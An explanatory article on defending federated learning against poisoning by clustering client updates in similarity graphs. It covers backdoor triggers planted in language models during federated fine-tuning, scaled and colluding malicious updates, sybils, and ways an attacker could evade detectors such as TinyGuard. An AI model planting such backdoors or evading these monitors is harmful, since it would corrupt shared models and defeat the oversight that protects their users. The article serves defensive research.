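# Graph-based clustering of client updates as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

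## How does federated learning work, and how can a client poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. This approach keeps private data off the server but gives every participant direct influence over the shared model. In a poisoning attack, a participant sends changes that damage the model or hide unwanted behaviour in it. One family of defences compares the changes participants send, draws a graph linking similar ones, and searches the graph's structure for signs of attackers.

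### One training round

The participants are known as clients. Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client sends back its result. The difference between the model it returns and the model it received is the client's update, one long vector with an entry for every trainable parameter.
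4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model.

The standard rule for the last step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i$$

Here θ_t is the model at round t, Δ_i is the update from client i, n_i is the number of training examples that client i holds, and n is the total over all N clients. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of the returned models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. The server relies on each client to report how much data it holds, so a malicious client can overstate the figure. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a defence against hidden behaviour in federated models, therefore gives every client the same weight.

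Averaging works because all clients start the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but did better on the full training set than either network alone when they had started from the same values. The common starting point also makes it meaningful to compare one client's update with another's.

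Suppose three clients have equal weights and the model has only two parameters. Clients A and B are honest, meaning they follow the training procedure, and they send the updates (3, 1) and (3, 2). An attacker controls client C and trains it towards a different goal, which gives the update (−3, 3). The average is (1, 2), so C has changed the result, but the first parameter still moves in the same direction as in A's and B's updates. If C multiplies its update by ten and sends (−30, 30), the average becomes (−8, 11), and the model moves nearly in C's direction.

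C can do more if it knows or guesses what the others will send. For instance, it can freeze the model by sending (−6, −3), which makes the average (0, 0). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved more generally in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that if the server takes a weighted sum in which every client has a nonzero weight, a single malicious client can make the result any vector it likes. The server could cancel C's influence by setting C's weight to zero, but it would first have to find out that C is malicious.

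### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training data, for example by swapping labels, and then lets training run as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, as C did when it multiplied by ten. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) named model poisoning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and found it much more powerful than data poisoning alone. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), this is because an attacker who edits the update directly is not limited to updates that a client's training could really produce. A review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), cites work in which mislabelled data did little harm because averaging with honest updates diluted their effect.

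Attackers can both poison a client's data and manipulate its update. In their paper on *FedGraph*, a graph-based detector for the joint fine-tuning of language models, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had each malicious client poison half of its data and multiply its update by 1.2.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack makes the model worse at its task. A targeted attack changes what the model does on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Its best-known form is the backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Chen and colleagues attack a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and their simplest trigger is the made-up word "BadMagic". The malicious clients insert the word at a random place in some of their training sentences and teach the model to answer "Negative" even when the review is favourable. They want the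 model to still classify sentences correctly when the word is absent.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the server can defeat untargeted attacks by testing the performance of the models it receives. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, agree that these attacks are the easier kind to notice, although an honest client with very unusual data can look much like an attacker. A backdoor passes a performance test because the server does not know the trigger and the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

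Malicious clients may also coordinate their updates, and those that do are called colluders. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, an attack is usually more successful when all the colluders plant the same trigger, but it is also easier for the server to identify. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) also rates single-trigger attacks as easier to detect.

### What the server can see

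The server cannot search the training data for tampered examples, because the data never leave the clients, and keeping them private is a main reason for using federated learning. It also cannot monitor a client's training, so it has to look for poisoning in the updates it receives.

The server does not always have access to individual updates, because they can leak private information. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a text by the words it contains, where the non-zero entries of a client's update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that the server then cannot spot an unusual update or trace it to a client. A detector that compares clients therefore needs either access to each update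 or a way to compare them under encryption. Nguyen and colleagues developed an encrypted version of their own defence for this purpose.

A threat model sets out what the attacker and the defender can each do. In the usual one, the attacker fully controls fewer than half of the clients, including their data, their training and what they send. The attacker does not control the honest clients or the server, which follows its procedure faithfully but does not know how many clients are malicious. (Many authors call honest clients "benign" and malicious ones "Byzantine".) Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which defence the server runs, and Blanchard and colleagues let malicious clients see the honest updates before choosing their own.

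The server does not know how many clients are malicious, which matters for Krum, the aggregation rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed. Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours, and the number of neighbours depends on how many malicious clients the server expects. The limit of one half on the share of malicious clients matters because many detectors take the largest group of similar clients to be the honest one.

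That limit has to hold in every round, which is hard to guarantee when the server picks clients at random. If 40 per cent of a very large population of clients is malicious and the server draws ten, six or more of the ten will be malicious in about one round in six. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by using ten clients in total, at most four of them malicious, and having all ten take part in every round.

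### Scoring a detector

A detector flags some clients as malicious, and the server leaves their updates out of the average. Suppose it examines ten clients, four of them malicious, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 3 | 1 |
| Honest clients | 1 | 5 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags, here 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest clients that it flags, here 1 out of 6, or about 17 per cent. Some papers, such as *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), instead report the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious clients that the detector misses, or 100 per cent minus the TPR. With four malicious clients, the TPR in a single round can only be a multiple of 25 per cent, so a figure such as the 92.5 per cent in some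 of Chen and colleagues' results has to be an average over many rounds.

*FedDLAD* (2025), another detection method, treats the two errors as separate problems: malicious clients that stay among the trusted ones can still compromise the model, and honest clients that the server excludes no longer contribute what they learned. In the table above, the server averages six updates, one of them malicious, so the malicious share falls from 40 per cent to about 17 per cent. If a detector's FPR is higher than its TPR, the malicious share rises instead, and the server would have done better to keep every client.

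TPR and FPR describe the detector, while the attack success rate (ASR) describes the trained model. ASR is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues measure it on inputs with the trigger and again on inputs without it. In one test, the attacker wanted LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an open language model, to give insulting replies. With FedAvg and no defence, the ASR was 92 per cent with the trigger and 3 per cent without it, so the backdoor worked. In another test, with the same triggers, the attacker wanted the model to comply with requests that it would normally refuse. The ASR was 44 per cent both with and without the trigger. Training had apparently made the model more compliant in general, and the trigger made no difference. A high ASR is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the rate without the trigger is low.

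### Heterogeneous data

Honest clients send different updates because their data differ. One person's phone might hold mostly photographs of dogs and another's mostly receipts. The literature calls such data heterogeneous or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). The differences spread out the honest updates, which makes it harder for a detector to identify what a normal one looks like.

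Researchers usually create heterogeneity artificially, by dividing a public data set among simulated clients. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution. The parameter α controls how much these proportions vary between clients. When α is very large, all clients have practically the same mix of classes, and as α approaches zero, each client holds examples of only one class. Heterogeneity can severely harm training even without an attack. On a data set of small images in ten classes, plain FedAvg reached 30.1 per cent accuracy in the most skewed settings, while a model trained on all the data in one place reached 86.0 per cent.

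If a data set is divided into five groups and α is the Dirichlet parameter for each group, a client holds on average 20 per cent of its data in any given group. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 33 percentage points, so many clients have almost nothing in some groups and a great deal in others. With α = 10, the standard deviation is about 6 points.

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by each class's share of the whole data set, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses α itself for every class. With ten equally common classes, an α of 0.5 in the second paper is equivalent to an α of 5 in the first. The meaning of α also depends on how the data are grouped. Chen and colleagues sort their training texts into five groups by length and use α = 0.9 in their main experiments. Clients whose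 texts differ in length may still cover much the same subjects, so their data probably differ less than the data of, say, a hospital and a bank.

### From updates to a graph

A full update to a large language model would have billions of entries. Chen and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and, for each selected weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. When the thin matrices have width 32, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters has 16,777,216 trainable ones, roughly a quarter of one per cent, and each client's update covers only those.

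That is still a very long vector, but a graph lets the server work with the relations between clients instead. A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. An edge can have a weight, a number that expresses how strong the connection is. In the graphs these defences use, each client is a node, an edge joins two clients whose updates are similar by some chosen measure, and the edge's weight records how similar they are. Ten clients form 45 pairs, so the server has at most 45 weights to examine, rather than ten vectors with nearly 17 million entries each.

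## How does the server build a graph from client updates?

The server calculates one number for each pair of updates and stores the results in the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every client. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of the edge between clients i and j, and a zero means that they have no edge. The designer of a detector first has to choose a measure of similarity, decide which pairs should be joined by an edge, and decide whether the server should keep results from earlier rounds.

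### Measuring similarity

According to *ProDiGy* (2025), a defence that scores clients by how close their updates are, the most popular measures are cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two updates:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. In the denominator, ‖Δ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

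Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between two updates. A small distance means that the updates are alike, so the server joins two clients when the distance between them is below some cut-off c:

$$A_{ij}=1 \ \text{ if } \ \|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|<c, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The Gaussian kernel turns the distance into a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *FedCut*, a defence against colluders, use it in this form, where g_i is the update from client i:

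$$A_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|g_i-g_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The parameter σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

Suppose four clients send the updates P = (1, 0), Q = (0.9, 0.3), R = (3, 0) and S = (0, 1). With a cut-off of 1.5 and σ = 1, the measures give these results:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Edge with cut-off 1.5 | Gaussian weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
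| P and Q | 0.95 | 0.32 | yes | 0.95 |
| P and R | 1.00 | 2.00 | no | 0.14 |
| P and S | 0.00 | 1.41 | yes | 0.37 |
| Q and R | 0.95 | 2.12 | no | 0.11 |
| Q and S | 0.32 | 1.14 | yes | 0.52 |
| R and S | 0.00 | 3.16 | no | 0.01 |

All three measures rate P and Q as similar, but they give different results for P and R. R points in exactly the same direction as P and is three times as long. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it gives the pair its highest possible score. P is closer in Euclidean distance to S, which lies at right angles to it, than to R, so no cut-off on Euclidean distance can join P to R without also joining P to S.

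Chen and colleagues chose cosine similarity for FedGraph because the length of an honest update depends on how much data the client has and on its learning rate, while the direction shows what the client is training towards. But a malicious client can multiply its update by ten without changing its cosine similarity to any other client's update. A detector based on cosine similarity therefore needs a separate safeguard against overlong updates. FLAME, for example, compares directions and then shrinks any update longer than the median. FedGraph has no such step, so a scaled-up update that escapes detection goes into the average at its full length.

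Updates usually shrink as training converges, which is a problem for measures that depend on length. If all four updates in the example halve in length, the distances between them also halve, and a cut-off of 1.5 joins every pair except R and S. The cosine similarities stay the same. A server that uses distances therefore has to adjust its cut-off or its σ during training, and FedCut chooses a new σ in every round.

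Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance differ only in that cosine similarity ignores the length of the updates. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) shows that if two vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity equals 1 − d²/2, where d is the Euclidean distance between them. FedGraph joins two clients when their cosine similarity is above 0.8. This is the same as joining clients whose updates are less than 37 degrees apart, or less than 0.63 apart after every update is scaled to length 1. Schubert also calls it a myth that cosine similarity is better suited to vectors with very many entries.

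A cosine similarity of 0.8 is far higher than chance would produce between vectors with 16,777,216 dimensions. Two random directions in that space have a similarity of around 1/4,096, positive or negative. If two clients' updates are much more similar than that, their training must have had something in common, such as the starting model, the task or the attacker's goal.

### The whole update or part of it

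The server can compare clients using only part of each update. *FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a defence against backdoors in image classifiers, uses only the last layer of the network, which has one row of weights for each class. Training on a picture of a dog changes the "dog" row in one direction and the other rows in the opposite direction, so the sum of the changes in each row roughly indicates what the client trained on. With ten classes, FedGrad compares two lists of ten numbers per client, one from the weights and one from the layer's constant terms.

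The argument for this shortcut is that most of an update has little to do with the backdoor, so comparing whole updates mainly measures unrelated differences. Chen and colleagues disagree in the case of language models, arguing that the layers depend on one another and that a server that inspects them separately risks false alarms.

It is unclear whether comparing only the last layer works better than comparing whole updates. In one test on small images in ten classes, the backdoor worked on 5 per cent of the attacker's inputs under FedGrad, which uses the last layer, and on 71 per cent under FLAME, which compares whole updates. But the two defences differ in many other ways, so the choice of layer may not explain the gap. FedGrad's approach also depends on a last layer with a manageable number of classes, and LoRA fine-tuning often freezes the last layer of a language model, which leaves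 no updates from that layer to compare.

### Thresholded and fully weighted graphs

A thresholded graph keeps only the edges above some similarity. FedGraph builds one by drawing an edge when the cosine similarity is above 0.8 and using the similarity as the edge's weight. A fully weighted graph, such as FedCut's, keeps an edge between every pair, however low its similarity.

Because of the edge threshold, a small difference in similarity can decide whether two clients are connected. Similarities of 0.79 and 0.81 correspond to angles of about 38 and 36 degrees, but only the second pair gets an edge. The server treats a pair at 0.79 exactly like a pair at 0, and any method that only counts edges treats 0.81 like 0.99. This can change the graph drastically when many pairs lie close to the threshold. Six honest clients whose similarities to one another are all 0.79 appear as six isolated nodes,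 but if the similarities are all 0.81, they form a clique with 15 edges.

The Gaussian kernel avoids this jump. For updates of length 1 and σ = 0.5, a cosine similarity of 0.79 gives a weight of 0.43 and a similarity of 0.81 gives 0.47. The choice of σ still determines which updates count as close. If σ is very small, nearly all the weights are close to 0, and if it is very large, they are all close to 1.

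Thresholds remain popular because many graph methods only work if some pairs of clients are not connected. If the server keeps a weighted edge between every pair, all clients have the same number of neighbours and the whole graph is one clique. The server therefore has to discard the weak edges before it searches for cliques or counts neighbours. It can keep all the edges if it uses a method that splits the graph into groups based on the total weight of the edges between them.

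There is no obvious way for a server to set the threshold in practice. Chen and colleagues chose 0.8 after extensive experiments, to balance the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and also tried values from 0.70 to 0.90. Calculating those rates requires knowing which clients are malicious, and this information is available in a simulation but not to a real server. A real server would have to use a threshold from someone else's experiments, and a suitable value may well depend on the model, the length of local training and how different the clients' data are.

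### Graphs that change over time

Papers call a graph dynamic when its edges change from round to round. The simplest way to make one is to rebuild it every round, as FedGraph does by comparing only the current updates. An accidental resemblance between updates in round 5 then has no effect on the graph in round 6, but the server also discards useful evidence from earlier rounds.

The alternative is to accumulate similarities. Gu and colleagues treat the graph as a series of snapshots of the same clients, one for each round, and average the adjacency matrices after rescaling each one. FedGrad keeps a running average for each pair of clients:

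$$\bar{w}_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{m-1}{m}\,\bar{w}_{ij} + \frac{1}{m}\,w_{ij}^{t}$$

Here w is the similarity of clients i and j in the current round t, w̄ is its average, and m is the number of rounds in which both have taken part.

Averaging helps to separate lasting similarity from coincidence. Suppose two colluders and two honest clients have the following similarities over four rounds, and the threshold is 0.8:

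| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders, current round | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Colluders, average so far | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Honest pair, current round | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Honest pair, average so far | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

If the server rebuilds the graph each round, the edge between the colluders disappears in round 2. The accumulated graph keeps that edge in every round, while the honest pair has an edge only in round 1. Gu and colleagues used history because earlier research had found that methods without it could perform badly against colluders, and they report that their own tests confirmed its importance. But averaging reinforces any lasting similarity between clients, including similarity between two honest hospitals with similar patients.

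An average over all past rounds is also slow to change. Suppose an attacker takes over two clients after 50 rounds, and their similarity jumps from 0.3 to 0.95. Their average similarity will not pass 0.8 until 167 rounds later. Weighting recent rounds more heavily would make the average react faster, but FedCut and FedGrad weight all rounds equally.

Similarities can also change without an attack. Nguyen, Wong and colleagues observed that honest clients' models differ widely in the first rounds and grow more alike as training converges. FedGrad therefore uses another test at first and starts clustering clients by similarity only after training has gone on for some time. The change is also a problem for a fixed threshold, because a similarity of 0.8 between honest clients may be rare early in training and common later.

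### When only some clients take part

A server can rebuild its graph each round from the clients that take part, but a small random sample may lack the honest majority that many detectors rely on. Accumulating similarities across rounds is harder, because the server can compare two clients directly only when both take part in the same round. FedCut avoids this problem by assuming a fixed set of clients that all send an update every round.

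Nguyen, Wong and colleagues estimated that, with 100 clients, FedGrad would need roughly 25 rounds to obtain a similarity for every pair if 20 clients take part in each round, and about 50 rounds if 10 do. Direct comparisons alone could not cover every pair in that many rounds. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and a round with 20 participants covers 190 of them, so 25 rounds cover only 4,750 even if no pair repeats. With 10 participants, a round covers 45 pairs, and 50 rounds cover at most 2,250.

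A server that chooses clients at random will compare many pairs repeatedly before it reaches others. A standard probability calculation shows that comparing every pair directly would take about 230 rounds with 20 participants per round, and about 1,000 rounds with 10. After the number of rounds FedGrad estimates, the server would have compared only about 62 per cent and 37 per cent of the pairs, respectively.

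FedGrad's estimates are lower because they allow the server to infer a missing similarity through other clients. If A resembles B and B resembles C, then A should resemble C to some degree. Schubert's paper shows how far this reasoning goes. If x and z have cosine similarity a, and z and y have cosine similarity b, then

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\ \le\ \mathrm{sim}(x,y)\ \le\ ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

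When a and b are both 0.95, the missing similarity lies between 0.805 and 1, which is enough to draw an edge at a threshold of 0.8. When both are 0.8, it can be anything from 0.28 to 1. When both are 0.3, it can be anything from −0.82 to 1, so the server learns almost nothing. Inference therefore works within groups of nearly identical updates, such as those colluding clients may send, but not for the scattered updates of honest clients with very different data. Using several intermediaries can narrow the range. The bounds also assume that all the similarities come from the same three vectors, but FedGrad may have compared A with B in round 3 and B with C in round 20.

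Accumulating a graph over many rounds is impractical for a very large federation, such as a population of phones. If a server picks 100 out of 10,000 clients each round, it will select any given pair together only about once in 10,000 rounds. Accumulated graphs are better suited to a few dozen institutions that take part regularly.

### What the comparisons cost

A graph of N clients requires N(N−1)/2 comparisons. This number grows roughly with the square of N, from 1,225 for 50 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. Each comparison uses every entry of two updates. With 50 clients and 16.8 million entries per update, the comparisons require about 20 billion multiplications, whereas plain averaging needs fewer than a billion. The server must also hold all the updates at once, which takes about 3.4 gigabytes if each entry occupies four bytes.

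This computation is quick on modern hardware. Chen and colleagues timed FedGraph with 50 clients fine-tuning a LLaMA-2 model through LoRA. The server's part of the round rose from 0.11 to 0.75 seconds, and the whole round from 3.15 to 3.78 seconds, an increase of about 20 per cent.

The percentage overhead depends heavily on how long the clients train. In this test, each client took only two training steps per round, with five examples in each, and local training lasted about three seconds. The server's work does not depend on the number of training steps, so Chen and colleagues seem wrong to maintain that the relative overhead would stay similar with longer training. If local training took ten times as long, the extra 0.64 seconds would add only about 2 per cent. The measured figure therefore probably overstates the overhead for a federation of this size.

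The paper's estimates for larger federations look too optimistic. It puts the overhead at 2–3 per cent for 50 clients with 10 million parameters, 10–15 per cent for 200 clients with 100 million, and 30–40 per cent for 1,000 clients with a billion. (It gives about 40,000 pairs for 200 clients, but its own formula gives 19,900.) The number of pairs rises about 400-fold between the smallest and largest cases. Even if local training slows in proportion to model size, the overhead should rise by about the same factor, but the estimates rise only about 13-fold. A server with far more hardware could keep the overhead that low, but the paper gives no run times for the larger cases.

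Shorter vectors make each comparison faster. FedGrad still compares every pair, but because its vectors are so short, its server time in one test was about 1.2 times lower than Krum's. Whole updates can also be compressed. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) maps updates to vectors with fewer entries and proves that this very probably changes their similarities only slightly. Even a small error can remove an edge when the similarity is near the threshold. With an error parameter of 0.05, a true cosine similarity of 0.80 could come out as low as 0.71, and the edge would disappear if the threshold lay between those values.

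### Avoiding pairwise comparison

A server can also skip the graph and compare each client with a single summary of the group. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026), in *TinyGuard*, reduce each update to a short list of statistics, which includes:

- its length by three different measures, and the share of the length in each layer
- the mean, variance and skewness of its entries
- the share of entries close to zero
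- how much of the total size sits in the largest entries.

The server takes the median of each statistic across clients and flags any client whose statistics are unusually far from the medians. With 50 clients, it processes each update once instead of making 1,225 pairwise comparisons, so the work grows in proportion to the number of clients.

TinyGuard performed well in small experiments. With 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious, a digit classifier using TinyGuard reached an average accuracy of 96.7 per cent over four kinds of attack. The average was 75.8 per cent with Krum and 95.9 per cent with trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter. On an image model fine-tuned with LoRA, TinyGuard reached 69.9 per cent and trimmed mean 70.4 per cent.

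The speed advantage is less certain. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that total run times were sometimes similar to Krum's on small models. Their largest model had 22 million parameters, of which the clients trained only 220,000, and they tested at most 150 clients. They tested only attacks that damage accuracy, not attacks that plant a backdoor.

TinyGuard's bigger drawback is that it discards the relations between clients. Two updates, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3), can have identical statistics but point in quite different directions. Mahdavi and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to imitate an honest client's statistics while pushing the model in a harmful direction. As the imitation improved, the cosine similarity between the update and the harmful direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07. They conclude that it is mathematically impossible for an attack to be both stealthy and effective.

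That conclusion is too strong, because their experiment shows only that one search method failed to find such an update. An attacker could take an honest update and rearrange the entries within each layer so that the largest values are in the same positions as the largest values of the harmful direction. None of the statistics would change, but the update could point much closer to the harmful direction. The rearrangement would change the update's cosine similarity to other clients' updates.

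### When the server cannot see the updates

Every method so far assumes that the server can read each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. *FORTA* (2025), a paper on a defence for concealed updates, calls this conflict a fundamental challenge.

In one common design of secure aggregation, two clients agree on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the updates are (3, 1) and (3, 2) and the random vector is (50, −20). The server receives (53, −19) and (−47, 22). These add up to (6, 3), as the real updates do, so the server can still calculate the average. But their cosine similarity is about −1.00, while that of the real updates is 0.96, so a graph built from the vectors the server receives would not show which real updates are similar.

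Encrypted comparison offers a way round this. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, use homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The work is shared among two or more servers:

1. The clients encrypt their updates and multiply them by a random factor that is itself encrypted.
2. The servers calculate distances or similarities on the encrypted updates.
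3. The servers jointly decrypt the results, which still contain the random factor.
4. They compare the decrypted results in the ordinary way, because comparing numbers under encryption is slow.

The individual updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. Kasyap and colleagues report that, compared with two earlier systems with comparable guarantees, theirs runs up to 10 times faster than one and up to 100 times faster than the other.

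They did not use it to build a similarity graph, but they did run Krum, which needs the distance between every pair of updates. The random factor cancels out of cosine similarity, which ignores length, so a threshold of 0.8 would still work. Distances are still multiplied by it. The servers can rank them, which is all that Krum requires, but they cannot apply a fixed cut-off or a fixed σ, because they would have to adjust it for a factor they do not know.

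Some schemes reduce computation by making fewer comparisons. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), two servers calculate the cosine similarity between each client's update and one reference update, without either server seeing the clients' updates. This takes N comparisons instead of N(N−1)/2, but it does not show which clients resemble one another, so it cannot produce the graph.

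Even if the updates are perfectly encrypted, the servers can see from the finished graph which clients are alike. In a federation of hospitals, that could hint at which ones treat similar patients. Filtering can also affect what the clients learn about one another. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) found that defences such as Krum sometimes made it easier for a curious client to reconstruct other clients' data.

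## Which group in the graph is the malicious one?

Dividing the graph into groups puts clients with similar updates together, but it does not identify which group is malicious. If ten clients split into groups of six and four, the server still needs an assumption about how malicious updates differ from honest ones to tell which group is malicious. Detectors rely on two opposing assumptions.

The outlier assumption is that most clients are honest and send broadly similar updates because they are learning the same task. On this view, malicious updates lie apart from the main group, so the server should keep clients that resemble many others. The look-alike assumption is that malicious clients resemble one another more closely than honest clients do, because they share a goal while each honest client learns from different data. The server should therefore distrust clients that closely resemble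 others. A tight group of clients would look honest under the first assumption and malicious under the second.

### Sniper: keeping the largest clique

Sniper is a direct application of the outlier assumption. Cao, Lin and colleagues proposed it in *Understanding Distributed Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2019). In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It calculates the Euclidean distance between every pair of updates.
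2. It joins two clients with an edge if their distance is below a cut-off.
3. It finds the largest clique, meaning the largest set of clients in which every pair has an edge.
4. It averages the updates in that clique and ignores the rest.

Suppose seven clients send two-parameter updates and the cut-off is 1.5:

| Client | Update | Clients closer than 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (3, 1) | B, C, D |
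| B (honest) | (3, 2) | A, C, D |
| C (honest) | (4, 1) | A, B, D, E |
| D (honest) | (4, 2) | A, B, C, E |
| E (honest) | (5, 2) | C, D |
| F (malicious) | (−3, 3) | G |
| G (malicious) | (−3, 4) | F |

The largest clique is A, B, C and D. Sniper keeps those four and discards both malicious clients, so the average moves from (1.9, 2.1) to (3.5, 1.5), close to the honest average of (3.8, 1.6). Sniper also discards E, an honest client that has edges to C and D but is too far from A and B to be in the clique. With a cut-off of 2.3, E would have edges to all four and Sniper would keep every honest client.

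Finding the largest clique is easy with seven clients, because they form only 127 possible groups. Each extra client doubles the number of groups, and 50 clients form about a million billion. Building a clique one client at a time is much faster but can miss the largest one. If the server starts with C, adds D and then adds E, it can't extend the clique beyond three, because neither A nor B has an edge to E. To find the clique of four, it has to remove E, even though adding E looked reasonable.

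The maximum clique problem is NP-hard, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Good algorithms skip most of the groups. For example, no edge joins A and E, so they can skip every group that contains both. A search among a few dozen clients is therefore usually quick, but a dense graph of thousands could take too long to search.

Cao and colleagues report that Sniper cut the attack success rate to around 2 per cent even when a third of the participants were attackers. It did far worse in a later test in *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024). The attack in that paper aims to make a client with poor data look valuable, so that it earns a larger share of any reward, rather than to damage the model or plant a backdoor.

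Xu and colleagues ran Sniper in six settings, all with small images in ten classes. In three of them it never identified the malicious client, and in the others its true positive rate was at most 3.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Sniper can do worse than chance because it keeps the clients in the middle of the main group, and the malicious updates in this attack did not stand out. The test is little evidence of how Sniper performs against attackers who want to damage the model, but it shows that Sniper depends completely on malicious updates being outliers.

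### FoolsGold: distrusting clients that are too alike

Sniper also needs the honest clients to outnumber the malicious ones. This assumption is risky if one attacker can join the federation under many false identities, known as sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding all the images of one digit, and added sybils that labelled images of 1 as 7. With one sybil, the final model classified 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure was 96.2 per cent, because the two malicious clients outweighed the only honest client that held any 1s.

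Their defence, FoolsGold, does not need an honest majority. It reduces the weight of any client that closely resembles another, so extra sybils make the attack easier to see. It works on a fully weighted graph and never divides the clients into groups:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. Two sybils may send different updates in any one round, because they train on different random batches, but their totals point in much the same direction.
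2. It calculates the cosine similarity s between every pair of totals. For deep networks, it uses only the last layer.
3. For each client i, it records v, the client's highest similarity to any other client.
4. It applies a correction that Fung and colleagues call pardoning. If client j has a higher v than client i, the server reduces the similarity that it counts against i:

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j} \quad \text{if } v_j > v_i$$

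5. It gives each client the weight 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and then scales the weights so that the largest is 1.
6. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 by replacing each weight α with ln(α/(1−α)) + 0.5 and cutting off anything outside that range.

Pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble a colluder. Suppose sybils M and N have a similarity of 0.95. Honest client A has a similarity of 0.5 to M and 0.4 to N, and honest client B has a similarity of 0.1 to everyone. The steps then give these results:

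| Client | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Final weight without pardoning | Final weight with pardoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 1 |
| B (honest) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| M and N (malicious) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Client A's closest match is client M, but M has an even closer match in client N. The server treats this as evidence that M is the colluder and lets A keep its full weight. M and N are each other's closest match, so neither keeps its full weight.

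FoolsGold scales the largest weight to 1, so at least one client always keeps its full influence. It therefore assumes that at least one client is honest. Fung and colleagues also require each class to appear in the data of at least one honest client, since otherwise the model could not learn that class.

In Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold blocked the attack even with 990 sybils and ten honest clients. They compared it with Multi-Krum, which removes the updates farthest from their neighbours and so relies on the outlier assumption. They gave Multi-Krum the exact number of sybils, but it still failed once sybils made up more than a third of the clients. The honest updates were so varied, and the sybils' updates so similar, that Multi-Krum removed honest clients. These tests left out FoolsGold's accumulated totals, which Fung and colleagues switched off in their main experiments and tested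 separately.

FoolsGold performed worst against a single malicious client, which has no accomplice sending similar updates. In one such test, on network traffic data, FoolsGold mistook an honest client for the attacker's accomplice. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a defence that catches small numbers of outliers.

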